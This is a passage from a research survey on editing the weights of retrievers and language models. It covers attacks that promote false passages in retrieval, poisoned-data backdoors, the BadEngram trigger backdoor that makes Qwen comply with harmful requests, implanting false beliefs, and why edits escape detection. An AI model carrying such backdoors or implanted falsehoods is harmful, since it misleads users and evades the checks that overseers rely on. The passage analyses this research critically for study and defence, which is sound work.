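After the 45° turn the order has flipped, although neither passage has changed. The ordinary passage scores higher than it did at the start, but it now ranks second because the ranking depends only on how the two scores compare. The order flips at about 39.5°, where the query points midway between the two passages.

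The example keeps the passages' vectors fixed. In practice, one model often encodes both queries and passages, so editing it also shifts the passages' vectors once the operator re-encodes the collection.

### Promoting false passages

CareAttack, the method in *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems*, edits a retriever so that it returns passages the attacker favours. In its threat model, the attacker controls the retriever's weights but not the language model that reads the passages. The attacker might upload an altered copy of an open retriever or tamper with an update before a company installs it. The company could also be the attacker, for instance a shopping site that edits its own retriever to promote certain products. The favoured passages may already be in the collection, or the attacker may add them.

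The method starts with a margin loss, which compares each favoured passage with each strong rival. The loss is the margin plus the rival's score minus the favoured passage's score, or zero if that is negative. It is therefore zero only when the favoured passage outscores the rival by at least the margin. With a margin of 0.1, the loss in the example is 0.1 + 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.40 before the edit and about 0.05 after the 45° turn.

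The gradient of this loss gives a direction in which to move the query's internal vector. CareAttack blends this direction with a second one, which points from the rival passages towards the favoured ones. It then uses a least-squares formula of the same form as MALMEN's to write the shifts for all the target queries into three late layers. In Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a retriever with about 600 million weights, this changes 1.6% of them. Editing for 100 queries took about 36 minutes on one GPU.

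The tests used 100 target queries from each of three question sets, and collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. Each query had five false passages to promote, so the best possible score was all five in the top five results.

| Average number of favoured passages in the top five | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, before | After | BGE-M3, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.65 | 4.93 | 3.18 | 4.90 |
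| MS MARCO | 1.87 | 4.84 | 2.41 | 4.89 |
| HotpotQA | 4.72 | 5.00 | 4.87 | 4.99 |

The paper's headline figures are for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. The HotpotQA results add little evidence, because both retrievers already returned nearly all the false passages before being edited.

All the "before" scores come from collections that already contained the false passages. On Natural Questions, the unedited Qwen retriever returned more than half of these passages, so they must have matched the queries well. The table therefore measures how much an edit adds to the effect of planting the passages, not whether an edit could push an unrelated passage to the top.

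The answers that a language model gave after reading the top five passages separate the two effects. For Mistral-7B, the share of answers containing the false claim was:

| | Clean collection | False passages added | Passages added and retriever edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3% | 73% | 98% |
| MS MARCO | 3% | 47% | 93% |
| HotpotQA | 7% | 94% | 96% |

Planting the passages accounted for most of the attack's success on Natural Questions and nearly all of it on HotpotQA. The edit mattered most on MS MARCO, where it roughly doubled the success rate. LLaMA-7B showed the same pattern at lower rates. Both language models date from 2023, and a newer one might be less likely to accept false passages. But it would have little to compare them with, because the false passages filled all five of the top places. On Natural Questions, the average number of correct passages in the top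 five fell from 0.28 in the clean collection to 0.20 with the false passages added, and to 0.01 after the edit.

The paper's measure of the effect on other queries is the average number of correct passages in their top five. Editing changed this average by only 0.002 to 0.021, depending on the retriever and the dataset, while LoRA fine-tuning changed it by 0.034 to 0.444.

This test of locality is easy to pass. The average stays the same if one query loses a correct passage and another gains one, and reshuffling among the other passages doesn't affect it. The unedited Qwen retriever found only 0.35 correct passages per target query on MS MARCO, so if the other queries are similar, a shift of 0.02 is about 6% of what it finds.

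Plain MEMIT, given the same queries in one batch, did almost as well as CareAttack. It put 4.90, 4.86 and 5.00 favoured passages in the Qwen retriever's top five on the three datasets. On BGE-M3 it was slightly weaker on two datasets but disturbed other queries less on those two. An attacker could therefore do almost as well with a general editing method from 2022, as long as the loss compares passages instead of predicting a word.

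### Adding documents to a generative search model

A closely related edit is useful for adding documents to some search systems. These systems use a generative retriever, a model that reads a query and writes out a document's identifier as a short sequence of code tokens. The model's weights store the link from queries to documents, so adding a document means changing the weights.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Editing for New Document Integration in Generative Information Retrieval*, measured how poorly such models retrieve documents they were not trained on. They trained models on 90% of a collection and treated the other 10% as new. On Natural Questions, DSI, an existing model of this kind, ranked the right document first for 65.5% of queries about old documents but only 7.1% about new ones.

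The fault was in the model's decoder, which writes the identifier. The encoder, which reads the text, placed new documents close to related old ones. The decoder got each token right about 40% of the time, but the complete identifier was among its first ten guesses for only 17% of queries.

The DOME method uses gradient descent to find new values and writes them into five decoder layers with a formula like MEMIT's. As in an ordinary language model, the edit makes a particular next token more likely. But identifier tokens come from a small vocabulary, so many different queries need the same next token, and gradient descent finds nearly the same change for all of them. DOME avoids this by starting from a target that is 30% the right token and 70% the model's original prediction, which differs from query to query. The right token's share rises to 100% over 50 steps.

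| Right document ranked first, Natural Questions | New documents | Old documents | Seconds per new document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on everything | 69.3% | 69.6% | Not reported |
| DSI++ (further training) | 67.4% | 67.4% | 3.54 |
| ROME | 20.1% | 28.5% | 20.23 |
| MEMIT | 60.9% | 65.4% | 12.62 |
| AlphaEdit | 61.6% | 64.7% | 12.12 |
| DOME | 68.6% | 69.2% | 2.14 |

The figure for old documents was 69.6% before any of these updates, so DOME barely lowered it. ROME's collapse is consistent with its record on long runs of edits to language models. MEMIT trails DOME by nearly eight points on new documents, a much larger gap than the one between MEMIT and CareAttack. Scale may explain the difference, since CareAttack handled 100 queries at a time and DOME had to add a tenth of a collection.

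DOME also needs a separate model to write several sample questions for each new document. With only one question per document, its success rate dropped to 50.6%. Zhang and colleagues chose which layers to edit by replacing each layer's output with an average and measuring how much retrieval worsened. Moving the edit three layers earlier lowered the score by about 3 points, and moving it four layers later lowered it by 15. This is modest evidence that a "locate" step can help in this kind of model, though they compared only three ranges of layers.

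The procedure doesn't depend on questions being paired with the right documents, so it would presumably add wrong pairs just as easily. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

### Backdoors from poisoned training data

Most earlier attacks on search systems planted passages in the collection and did not change the retriever. Attacks that put a backdoor in the retriever itself mostly poisoned its training data. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor that is triggered by a grammatical error in the query. Their attacker never sees the model's weights but can alter some of its training data and plant passages in the collection.

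Retrievers usually learn from pairs of a question and the passage that answers it. Training pulls the vectors for the question and its passage together and pushes other passages away. Long and colleagues put grammatical errors into both the question and the passage in 20% of the pairs, which taught the retriever to match questions containing errors with passages containing errors. They then put errors into 10,000 of the collection's 21 million passages to stand in for the attacker's text.

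When a query contained errors, at least one of those passages reached the top five in 8.8% to 52.2% of cases across five question sets. For correctly written queries, the rate was at most 1.5%. Ordinary accuracy fell only slightly. On Natural Questions, the right passage appeared in the top five for 67.4% of correctly written queries, compared with 68.5% for a retriever trained on clean data.

Long and colleagues' attack is much harder to aim than an edit. In one of their examples, an ungrammatical question about the actor who plays Hagrid in the Harry Potter films brings up an advertisement for a fringed skirt. The attack affects anyone who makes a grammatical mistake, whatever they are asking about, but the attacker can't choose one question and change what people find when they ask it correctly. CareAttack can do this and needs none of the original training data. It does need the model's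 weights, but anyone can download those for an open retriever, and controlling a fifth of someone else's training data seems much harder.

### Keeping a concept out of the results

The opposite aim is to stop a retriever from returning documents about some concept, perhaps because they are private or break a policy. Duan, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this unlearning in *C²U in RAG*, but they mean only that the documents no longer appear in the results. They make no claim about what the model retains.

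The C²U method turns the query's vector away from the concept by at most 0.2 radians, or about 11°, and leaves the retriever's weights and the stored passage vectors unchanged. It therefore isn't an edit either, but it makes directly the kind of change that an edit to a retriever makes through the weights.

A few example documents define the concept. C²U averages their vectors, subtracts the average for unrelated material and uses the result to decide which way to turn a query's vector and how far. It leaves queries far from the concept unchanged. The tests covered five datasets and four retrievers, with concepts such as a scientific topic, a film genre or the sentiment of a review.

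The effect was small. Before the change, 94.7% of queries aimed at a concept returned at least one document about it in the top five, compared with 90.5% afterwards. The drop varied a good deal between retrievers, and on Amazon reviews it was 14 percentage points with one and 2 with another. On average, unrelated queries returned the right documents slightly more often and unwanted documents 5.65 points less often.

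The 11° limit is part of the reason. About three-quarters of the queries aimed at a concept hit the limit, and in the example at the start of this section, a turn of that size narrows the gap between the two passages but doesn't change their order. The test was also demanding, because each collection had only 400 documents, 100 of them about the concept, and even one of those 100 in the top five counted as a failure.

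Stronger interventions worked better, but most of them had drawbacks. RAG Embedder Control, an existing method that Duan and colleagues adapted, cut the rate by 48 points. It needed 400 labelled examples for each concept, and on the film dataset it raised the share of unrelated queries that returned unwanted documents by 25 points. DARE-GRL cut the rate by 25 points but made ordinary queries miss their target documents 29 points more often. A filter that used labels marking which documents were about the concept cut the rate by almost 11 points without harming other queries, but someone has to supply those labels first.

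Hiding a whole topic from every query about it is therefore much harder than pushing five passages up for a known query. But CareAttack almost completely hid one answer to one known question, without removing anything, by filling all the places in the search results with other passages.

### Memory tables inside a language model

Some recent language models retrieve vectors from a large built-in table as they process text. Its rows are weights the model learned in training, so the table contains no readable passages.

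Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, introduced one such design, Engram, which comes from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Peking University. An ordinary transformer uses several of its early layers just to recognise a familiar name that spans several tokens. A table can supply the result in one step and leave those layers free for other work. At each token, Engram works as follows:

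1. Take the short word sequences that end at this token, such as the last two tokens and the last three.
2. Turn each sequence into row numbers with hash functions, which are fixed rules that scramble text into a number. The same sequence always leads to the same rows.
3. Join the rows into one vector, and compute a key and a value from it with two learned matrices.
4. Compare the key with the hidden state, which is the token's current vector and already carries information from the earlier text. The result is the gate, a number between 0 and 1.
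5. Multiply the value by the gate, blend in a little from nearby tokens and add the result to the hidden state.

The gate is needed because the lookup ignores context. The row for "Apple" is the same in a text about fruit as in one about computers. If h is the hidden state and k the key, both rescaled to length √d, where d is the number of entries in each, then the gate is

α = σ(h·k / √d)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When h and k point the same way, the gate is close to 1, and when they point in opposite directions it is close to 0. At right angles it is 0.5. A row that has nothing to do with the context therefore still comes through at half strength, unless training has taught the model to push its key away from such contexts.

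A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, too many for any table to have a row for each. Different sequences therefore share rows, and Engram uses several hash functions with tables of different sizes so that two sequences rarely share a row in every table.

The row numbers depend only on the text, so the computer can work them out early and fetch the rows from its ordinary memory, which is far cheaper than GPU memory. In one test, a table with 100 billion weights slowed the model by less than 3%. An Engram model with 27 billion weights in total scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, than a model with no table that had the same size and used the same amount of computation.

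Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model released in August 2026, has a similar table. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) gives its size as 125 billion weights plus 51 billion in the table, which feeds into a single layer. Enlarging the table kept improving the model's predictions of text, but its scores on practical tests levelled off. In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) call this design Per-Layer Embedding. It follows the same steps as Engram, except that Qwen's hidden state has four parallel branches, each with its own gate.

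In a table of this kind, an editor can change either the rows or the weights that compute the key, the value and the gate, which Fogel and colleagues call the fusion parameters. Changing a row affects only texts that contain its sequence or another sequence that shares the row, whereas updating an ordinary weight matrix shifts the output for every key that overlaps with the target's key. Locality should therefore be good for row edits, but generality should be poor because a paraphrase leads to different rows. Everything the model looks up passes through the fusion parameters, so changing them can affect any text.

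### BadEngram

Fogel and colleagues used both targets to plant backdoors. In their threat model, an attacker downloads an open model, changes only its memory component and shares the altered model.

The first model had 14.2 million weights and an Engram table in each of its four layers. It sorted made-up token sequences into five categories. The backdoor made it choose one particular category whenever a six-token trigger appeared.

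| Weights changed | Success with trigger | False alarms without it | Accuracy on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 rows | 30.5% | 0.0% | 99.95% |
| Fusion weights | 90.3% | 0.4% | 98.5% |
| Fusion weights and 72 rows | 96.6% | 0.1% | 99.6% |
| Fusion weights and about 39,000 rows | 95.9% | 0.4% | 89.3% |

The first row of results comes from a single run, and the others are averages over three. The 72 rows were those that the trigger's own sequences lead to. In a separate check, 42% of ordinary inputs still used at least one of them, because the tables were small and many sequences shared each row. An edit to a table is therefore less local when more sequences share each row. With 39,000 rows open to change, every ordinary input in that check used some of them, and accuracy fell by about ten points.

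Fogel and colleagues swapped parts between the altered and the original model to find out how the backdoor worked. Restoring the original contents of the rows cut its success rate from 96.6% to 0.15%, even though the trigger was still in the text. Closing the gates around the trigger cut it to 0.32%. The backdoor still worked 95% of the time when the gates were computed as in the original model, so most of its effect came from the altered values, not from the gates detecting the trigger. Token order also mattered, since the reversed trigger did almost nothing. The trigger's first five tokens alone gave a success rate of 80%.

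The second experiment had a more serious goal, which was to make Qwen3.8-Flash-Next comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Fogel and colleagues changed only the fusion weights, 32.8 million of them, or 0.019% of the model, whereas the 96.6% attack on the small model changed about 1.9% of its weights. They altered a separate copy of Qwen for each of two standard collections of harmful requests and tested it on requests held back from training.

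| Share of requests that drew a genuinely harmful answer | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original model, trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

These figures leave out answers that agreed to help but contained nothing usable. A language model judged the answers, and a human reviewer disagreed with it on only 2 of 165. Every request came inside a fixed jailbreak, a wording meant to get past a model's refusals, so the trigger wasn't working alone, but the jailbreak achieved almost nothing without the trigger.

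Success depended on the choice of trigger. A second trigger had a 67.0% success rate on HarmBench, and the model gave no harmful answers without it. The copy altered for AdvBench had a 45.0% success rate on HarmBench, although it gave harmful answers to 2.5% of requests without the trigger. On 100 harmless factual questions, the same copy got 84 right and the original model got 87 right, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

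The small model learned to choose a wrong category and Qwen learned to stop refusing, but neither experiment rewrote a fact. These results therefore don't show how well a memory table would hold a false claim about a drug, or whether the claim would survive a paraphrase. The experiments traced the backdoor's path only in the small model, so Qwen's backdoor may work differently inside.

The figure of 0.019% understates how much such an edit can affect. The changed weights process everything that Qwen retrieves from its table, for every text, and the altered model behaved normally without the trigger because its training had penalised any other behaviour. The edit changed none of the table's 51 billion weights, which is why the integrity check that Fogel and colleagues propose also covers the fusion weights.

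## What an edit changes and what it leaves alone

A model edited to place Liberty Island in Scotland may only produce the word "Scotland" after the island's name, or it may also use the new location when it works out a time zone or plans a journey. Depth is how much the model uses the new fact in its other reasoning, and spread is how much the edit disturbs answers that should have stayed the same. An edit can have a high success score with almost any combination of depth and spread.

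### The same answer to opposite prompts

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested how deep edits go by adding "not" to the prompt. In their running example, an edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but it also gives "English" after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not".

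They ran nine locate-then-edit methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. They also made edits from the negated sentence ("is not English") and tested the edited models with both prompts. The table gives the share of prompts on which Llama 3 8B, edited with AlphaEdit, produced exactly the object named in the edit.

| Dataset | Edit "is", prompt "is" | Edit "is", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is" |
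|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 83.0% |
| zsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 73.2% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 36.2% |

The location of the edit helps explain this result, since these methods make their change at the last token of the subject's name. A language model processes text from left to right, so its vector at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" comes next, and the edit makes "English" more likely in both cases. Later layers would have to reverse this effect when "not" appears, and the edit does nothing to make them do so.

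Liu and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. On Wiki-Counterfact, Llama gave the new object after "is not" only 4% to 8% of the time. Their main results also have no baseline from the unedited models, which might naturally finish "is not" with "English" because Darrieux spoke French. The results in the last column are harder to dismiss, because there the edit itself was a denial of the claim and the model usually went on to assert it.

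They also asked the edited Qwen model whether statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, the model gave the new object on 93% of ordinary prompts but answered "true" to the matching statement only 37% of the time. On MQuAKE the two figures were 70% and 15%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model labelled its own new answer false more often than guessing would. Some of this may be a general bias towards "false", since "true" was always the right answer.

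### Consequences several steps away

RippleEdits is a benchmark for the consequences of an edit. Some of its questions start from the edited subject and go one step further. For example, if an edit moves Liberty Island to Scotland, the model should say that visitors there pay in pounds. *SUIT* (2025) reports results on RippleEdits for 100 single edits about well-known subjects. AlphaEdit got 48% of the questions that go one step further right, and MEMIT got 26%. Both methods scored zero on questions that describe the subject without naming it, such as "Which country is the island with New York's most famous statue in?", and about 20% on facts that follow from the edit by simple logic. AlphaEdit also scored exactly 100% on two other parts of the benchmark. Such round numbers suggest that few questions counted towards some parts, so the scores are rough.

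The zero plausibly occurs because the model must first identify a subject that the question only describes, and by then its computation may already be past the layer that holds the edit. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) calls this "hopping too late" and counters it by writing the same fact into several layers. That raised ROME's accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points, a 96% improvement, but only from about 16% to about 32%.

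Some newer methods do better by editing a fact's consequences as well as the fact itself. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) edits the linked facts in a chain together. On 200 MQuAKE questions, it beat the best earlier method by a relative 6.3% on two-step questions and 15.8% on four-step ones. Every method in the comparison received the other changed facts in each chain, so the test doesn't show that a model can work them out on its own.

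*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) moves further from the original idea of an edit by training the model on stories built around the new fact and on questions that take several steps to answer. The model forgot only a little of the earlier material over five batches of updates, and its MMLU score didn't fall.

### How deeply a false fact takes hold

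In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared weight editing with this broader kind of training. They implanted 24 false facts, normally one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They defined "belief" as the extent to which the model treated an implanted fact like something from its ordinary training, and measured it in three ways.

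The first measure was whether the model used the false temperature in its reasoning. The model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen, or estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. None of these tasks mentions the false temperature, but it affects all the answers.

Three tests measured how well the edit resisted challenge. In the first, the model was told that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In the second, it had to find the errors in a text that repeated the false fact. In the third, another model argued against the fact over four turns of conversation.

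The last measure used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors, to separate true statements from false ones. An implant passed if the probe classified the false fact as true and the fact it replaced as false.

Each implanted fact came with several paragraphs of invented background. For weight editing, Slocum and colleagues broke this text into single-sentence claims and wrote them into the model with AlphaEdit. For synthetic document fine-tuning, they had a language model write 40,000 news articles, textbook pages and other documents that took the fact for granted, then used LoRA to train Llama on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also tried putting the fact in a persuasive system prompt.

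AlphaEdit did badly on every measure. It often implanted one detail or consequence without the rest, and adding more rewordings of each claim didn't help. With the system prompt, the model used the false fact in its work but tended to drop it when challenged. The models trained on documents kept most of the facts under pressure and sometimes cited the invented background to defend them. Longer reasoning made little difference. In a separate test on Qwen3 32B, the implanted facts survived up to about 1,200 tokens of deliberate self-examination.

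This comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which is meant for short triples. Slocum and colleagues found that long phrases before the subject or between subject and object made its edits worse. Their result is strong evidence that AlphaEdit can't insert a whole story, but weaker evidence that it fails on a single short claim. However, the negation and two-step tests used short claims, and those edits were shallow too.

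Even training on 40,000 documents failed to implant some false claims, mostly ones that contradict basic science or history, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. A model trained on that claim used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. Implanting tended to work better when the original model gave the false answer a higher probability.

A stricter probe caught more of the implants. Slocum and colleagues put 20 false facts and 20 true ones into Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes to tell true from false using these and 20 further facts, and tested each probe on a fact left out of its training. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the false events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before. Even a successful probe may be responding to the style of synthetic documents,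 so its success doesn't prove that the model represents the fact as false.

Models generally began to adopt the false facts after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. When Slocum and colleagues trained on paraphrases of a single description instead of varied documents, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on tasks that required using the fact. Direct questions therefore aren't enough to distinguish a deep implant from a shallow one.

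The size of the weight change seems to matter less. LoRA updates of rank one, the lowest possible, implanted facts weakly after one pass through the documents and strongly after ten. ROME's edits are also rank one, so their shallowness probably comes from optimising a single short statement rather than from the form of the update.

### False facts given in the prompt

Document training needs a new run for every false fact or set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to replace these with a single run. They trained Qwen3 8B on documents about many different false facts and put each document's fact in a marked field in the prompt. They wanted the model to treat any statement in that field as its own knowledge.

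A response counted as a success only if it acted on the fact and never cited the prompt as the source. On simple questions about facts absent from the training, the success rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. On some reasoning tests, the trained model came close to one trained separately on the fact in question, but it gave in more often when a user pushed back. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge remained hard to implant, as in the earlier work.

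Sutradhar and Roger took an internal measure with a tool that translates the vectors in a model's middle layers into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared no more often for a false fact in the marked field than for a true one. A further round of training raised the success rate, but this training penalised any mention of the field, so the model may only have learned not to mention it. The training and test facts also came from the same generator, and most of the results are for a single 8-billion-parameter model.

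The false claim here is in the prompt, where anyone with access can read it, so the weight change doesn't edit any particular fact. After one expensive training run, each new false fact takes only a sentence in the prompt.

### What locality tests miss

Locality tests check a small sample of what an edit might have disturbed. *CounterMoral* describes the usual test in the EasyEdit library, which uses ten prompts per edit about cases similar to the edited one and counts how often the model still gives its original answer. *HoReN* (2026) compares the original and edited models token by token over the length of the expected answer. CounterFact's test is looser because it only compares the old answer with the new one.

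In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu and colleagues tested whether such scores respond to real changes in a model. They used MEMIT to edit 2,000 facts into Llama 3 8B and varied the multiplier on C, which controls how strongly the update protects old keys. They also counted how many unrelated prompts had the same most likely next token before and after the edit.

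| Multiplier on C | CounterFact, usual score | CounterFact, same top token | zsRE, usual score | zsRE, same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.3% | 100% | 38.5% | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 95.4% | 39.4% | 82.6% |
| 15,000 (standard) | 87.7% | 76.8% | 43.4% | 43.6% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 74.1% | 42.9% | 29.4% |

Cutting the protection by a factor of 10,000 changed the usual scores by less than four points, but agreement on the top token fell by 21 points on CounterFact and 53 on zsRE. AlphaEdit and MEMIT also differ by only half a point on the usual CounterFact score, while top-token agreement was 71% for AlphaEdit and 77% for MEMIT. AlphaEdit's guarantee for old keys is evidently weaker in practice than in theory.

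A new top token doesn't always mean a lost fact, since the model might just begin with a name where it used to begin with "The". These are also the effects of 2,000 edits at once, and a single edit would disturb the model far less. A drop in top-token agreement therefore probably overstates how much knowledge the model loses, although the usual scores probably miss some of the change in its behaviour.

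To avoid relying on a fixed list of prompts, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, added random noise to the embeddings of the edit prompt and measured how similar the model's final vectors were before and after the edit. On a scale where an unedited model scores 100, GPT-2 XL scored 68 when edited with AlphaEdit and 54 with ROME. A low score isn't necessarily bad, because a slightly altered edit prompt is close to a paraphrase, and a good edit should change the answer to a paraphrase.

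Editing can also affect how a model chooses between its own remembered answer and a different one in a retrieved document, which no question-and-answer test measures. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested this choice using only facts that the edits hadn't touched.

After 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5 7B with a cautious form of LoRA, the MMLU score was unchanged at 62.75%. But the strength of the model's preference varied 36% less from fact to fact, so it distinguished less between cases. Random weight changes of a similar size had almost no such effect. Anand then gave the model a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading document for every question. Accuracy fell from 59% before the edits to 47% with LoRA and 45% with MEMIT. Real searches seldom return such a misleading mixture. The LoRA edits had also damaged the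 model in other ways, since its perplexity had tripled.

### Damage from many edits

A model's general ability holds up at first and then falls, sometimes abruptly. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that with most methods, benchmark scores fell after only a few dozen edits. After 10,000 edits in sequence, the edited models answered every input with an empty string or random characters. Models trained to follow instructions declined more slowly. Larger models held up better under ROME, but size made no clear difference under MEMIT.

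The limit has since risen to thousands of edits for some combinations of model and method, but not all. Three of the five pairings Anand tested scored no better than chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits. AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5 7B was one of them. Edit success stayed at 100%, and locality looked normal. Anand had estimated the keys to protect from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have made the collapse more likely. Even so, a high edit success score after thousands of edits, like the one Suresh and Hariharan obtained for Qwen2.5 3B, doesn't show that the model still works.

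Much of the damage comes from making edits one after another. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited Llama 3 8B with MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Both methods failed after about 2,000 sequential edits, but a single batch of 10,000 still worked. They attribute this to the weight changes accumulating. The upper bound on the total change grows linearly with the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, but only logarithmically for methods that protect the keys of earlier edits, as AlphaEdit does.

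Liu and colleagues propose a sequential formula that keeps a running record of all the keys and subtracts what the current weights already return for the new key. In exact arithmetic, it gives the same matrix as a single batch, and the limit on the total change stops growing. On a real computer, rounding errors can build up across steps.

*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size. A weight matrix amplifies some directions of its input much more than others. The model's general abilities depend heavily on these dominant directions, and repeated edits gradually disrupt the directions. A method that protects them preserved far more of the models' abilities in runs of up to 20,000 edits. SPHERE uses much the same idea.

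None of this helps much against someone who wants to change one fact, because even in the 2024 tests, most methods left benchmark scores unchanged for about the first 20 edits.

### Why a single edit can be so selective

An edit can affect one prompt and almost nothing else. *Stealth edits to large language models* (2024) studies edits that take effect only when the model's vector at a chosen layer is close enough to the vector for one chosen prompt. It proves an upper bound on the chance that another prompt triggers the edit by accident.

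It depends on a quantity called intrinsic dimension. Take two random prompts, and let x and y be the vectors that the model produces for them at the chosen layer. Let p be the probability that (x − y)·y is at least δ, a threshold near zero. The intrinsic dimension is

n = −1 − log₂ p

When δ is zero, the condition means that x extends at least as far as y in y's direction, so a detector tuned to y would also respond to x. n is higher when such overlaps are rarer. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, n equals d.

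The chance that a random prompt activates the edit is then at most 2^(−(1 + n)/2), with δ set by the detector's sensitivity. This limit is about 1 in 1,450 for n = 20 and about 1 in 1.5 million for n = 40.

Experiments on Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba, which has a different design, agreed with the theory. Intrinsic dimension was much lower than the number of entries in the vectors, and it peaked about halfway through the model, where edits also worked best. From the middle layers onwards, almost no other prompt in the test sets activated an edit. Edits were less selective in the early layers, where intrinsic dimension was low. Intrinsic dimension therefore predicts how precisely someone can edit a model, whether to correct it or to tamper with it.

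The theorem covers edits meant to change the answer to one prompt only. ROME and its successors are less selective by design, because their edits are meant to carry the new answer over to paraphrases.

### What "hard to detect" means

An edit is hard for a particular checker to detect when no test the checker has the resources to run flags edited models much more often than unedited ones. How hard it is to detect depends on what the checker can see.

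| The checker has | Possible checks | What makes detection hard |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Ask questions and read the answers | Few questions give a changed answer, and the checker may not know the right one |
| The weights | Also examine every matrix and internal vector | Ordinary training may leave patterns that look like an edit |
| The weights and the original model | Also subtract one set of weights from the other | The difference proves a change but doesn't say what it means |

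An edit that is obvious to someone who can compare the original and edited weights can therefore be nearly invisible to a customer who sees only a chat window. Calling an edit "stealthy" means very little without specifying what the observer has access to.

Ordinary benchmarks are a weak check for edits. Suppose a model can answer questions about a million facts and an edit has changed one of them. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions. If each tested a different fact, picked at random from the million, the chance of including the edited one would be 1.4%. If the benchmark did include it, the score would drop by 0.007 percentage points, which is too little to notice. The benchmark would need 950,000 questions to have a 95% chance of including the edited fact.

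The odds improve quickly when an edit spreads. If it changes N answers out of a million, the chance that q random questions hit at least one is about

1 − (1 − N/1,000,000)^q

If an edit changes 1,000 answers, 3,000 random questions are enough for a 95% chance of hitting at least one of them, though the checker would still have to recognise the answer as wrong. Good locality makes an edit useful for honest corrections, but it also hides a dishonest edit from random testing. A checker who already suspects a topic has a much better chance of finding the edit.

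Tests of a model's answers also apply only to its current version. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no amount of such testing can guarantee how the model will behave after a later update.

### The price of depth

Shallow edits are easier to expose once a checker knows which topic to test. The checker can pose the claim as a true-or-false question, negate it, or describe the subject without naming it, and see whether the answers contradict one another. This works even if the checker doesn't know the truth. But most users won't run these tests. A patient who asks what a drug is for will probably ask once, in plain words, and shallow edits work well on direct questions like that.

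A deeper implant holds up when the model is closely questioned about it, but it takes millions of tokens of text, while ROME needs one sentence and a couple of seconds. The difference in cost is small. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 per fact to generate 40,000 documents with one commercial model and estimated $16 with a cheaper one.

Deep implants also tend to come up in unrelated contexts. One of the false facts was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results and unanimous approval. A model trained on it brought up Relyvrio when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. Such stray mentions make a random test more likely to find the implant. Adjusting the training reduced them but did not eliminate them. Sutradhar and Roger also found that models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things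 from invented ones.

Someone who wants a false answer to one plain question therefore has little reason to make the edit deep. Depth matters more when the model has to act on the false claim, such as when writing code or comparing treatments for a doctor who never asks about it directly.

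## Experiments in suppressing or reshaping information

A malicious edit can replace a fact, bias a judgement, remove a subject from a model's answers or plant a falsehood that spreads to other systems. Researchers have tested replacement in the most detail. Their experiments measured what models produce, but none followed people who relied on the answers, so every claim about effects on the public is inferred from laboratory results.

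### Replacing a fact

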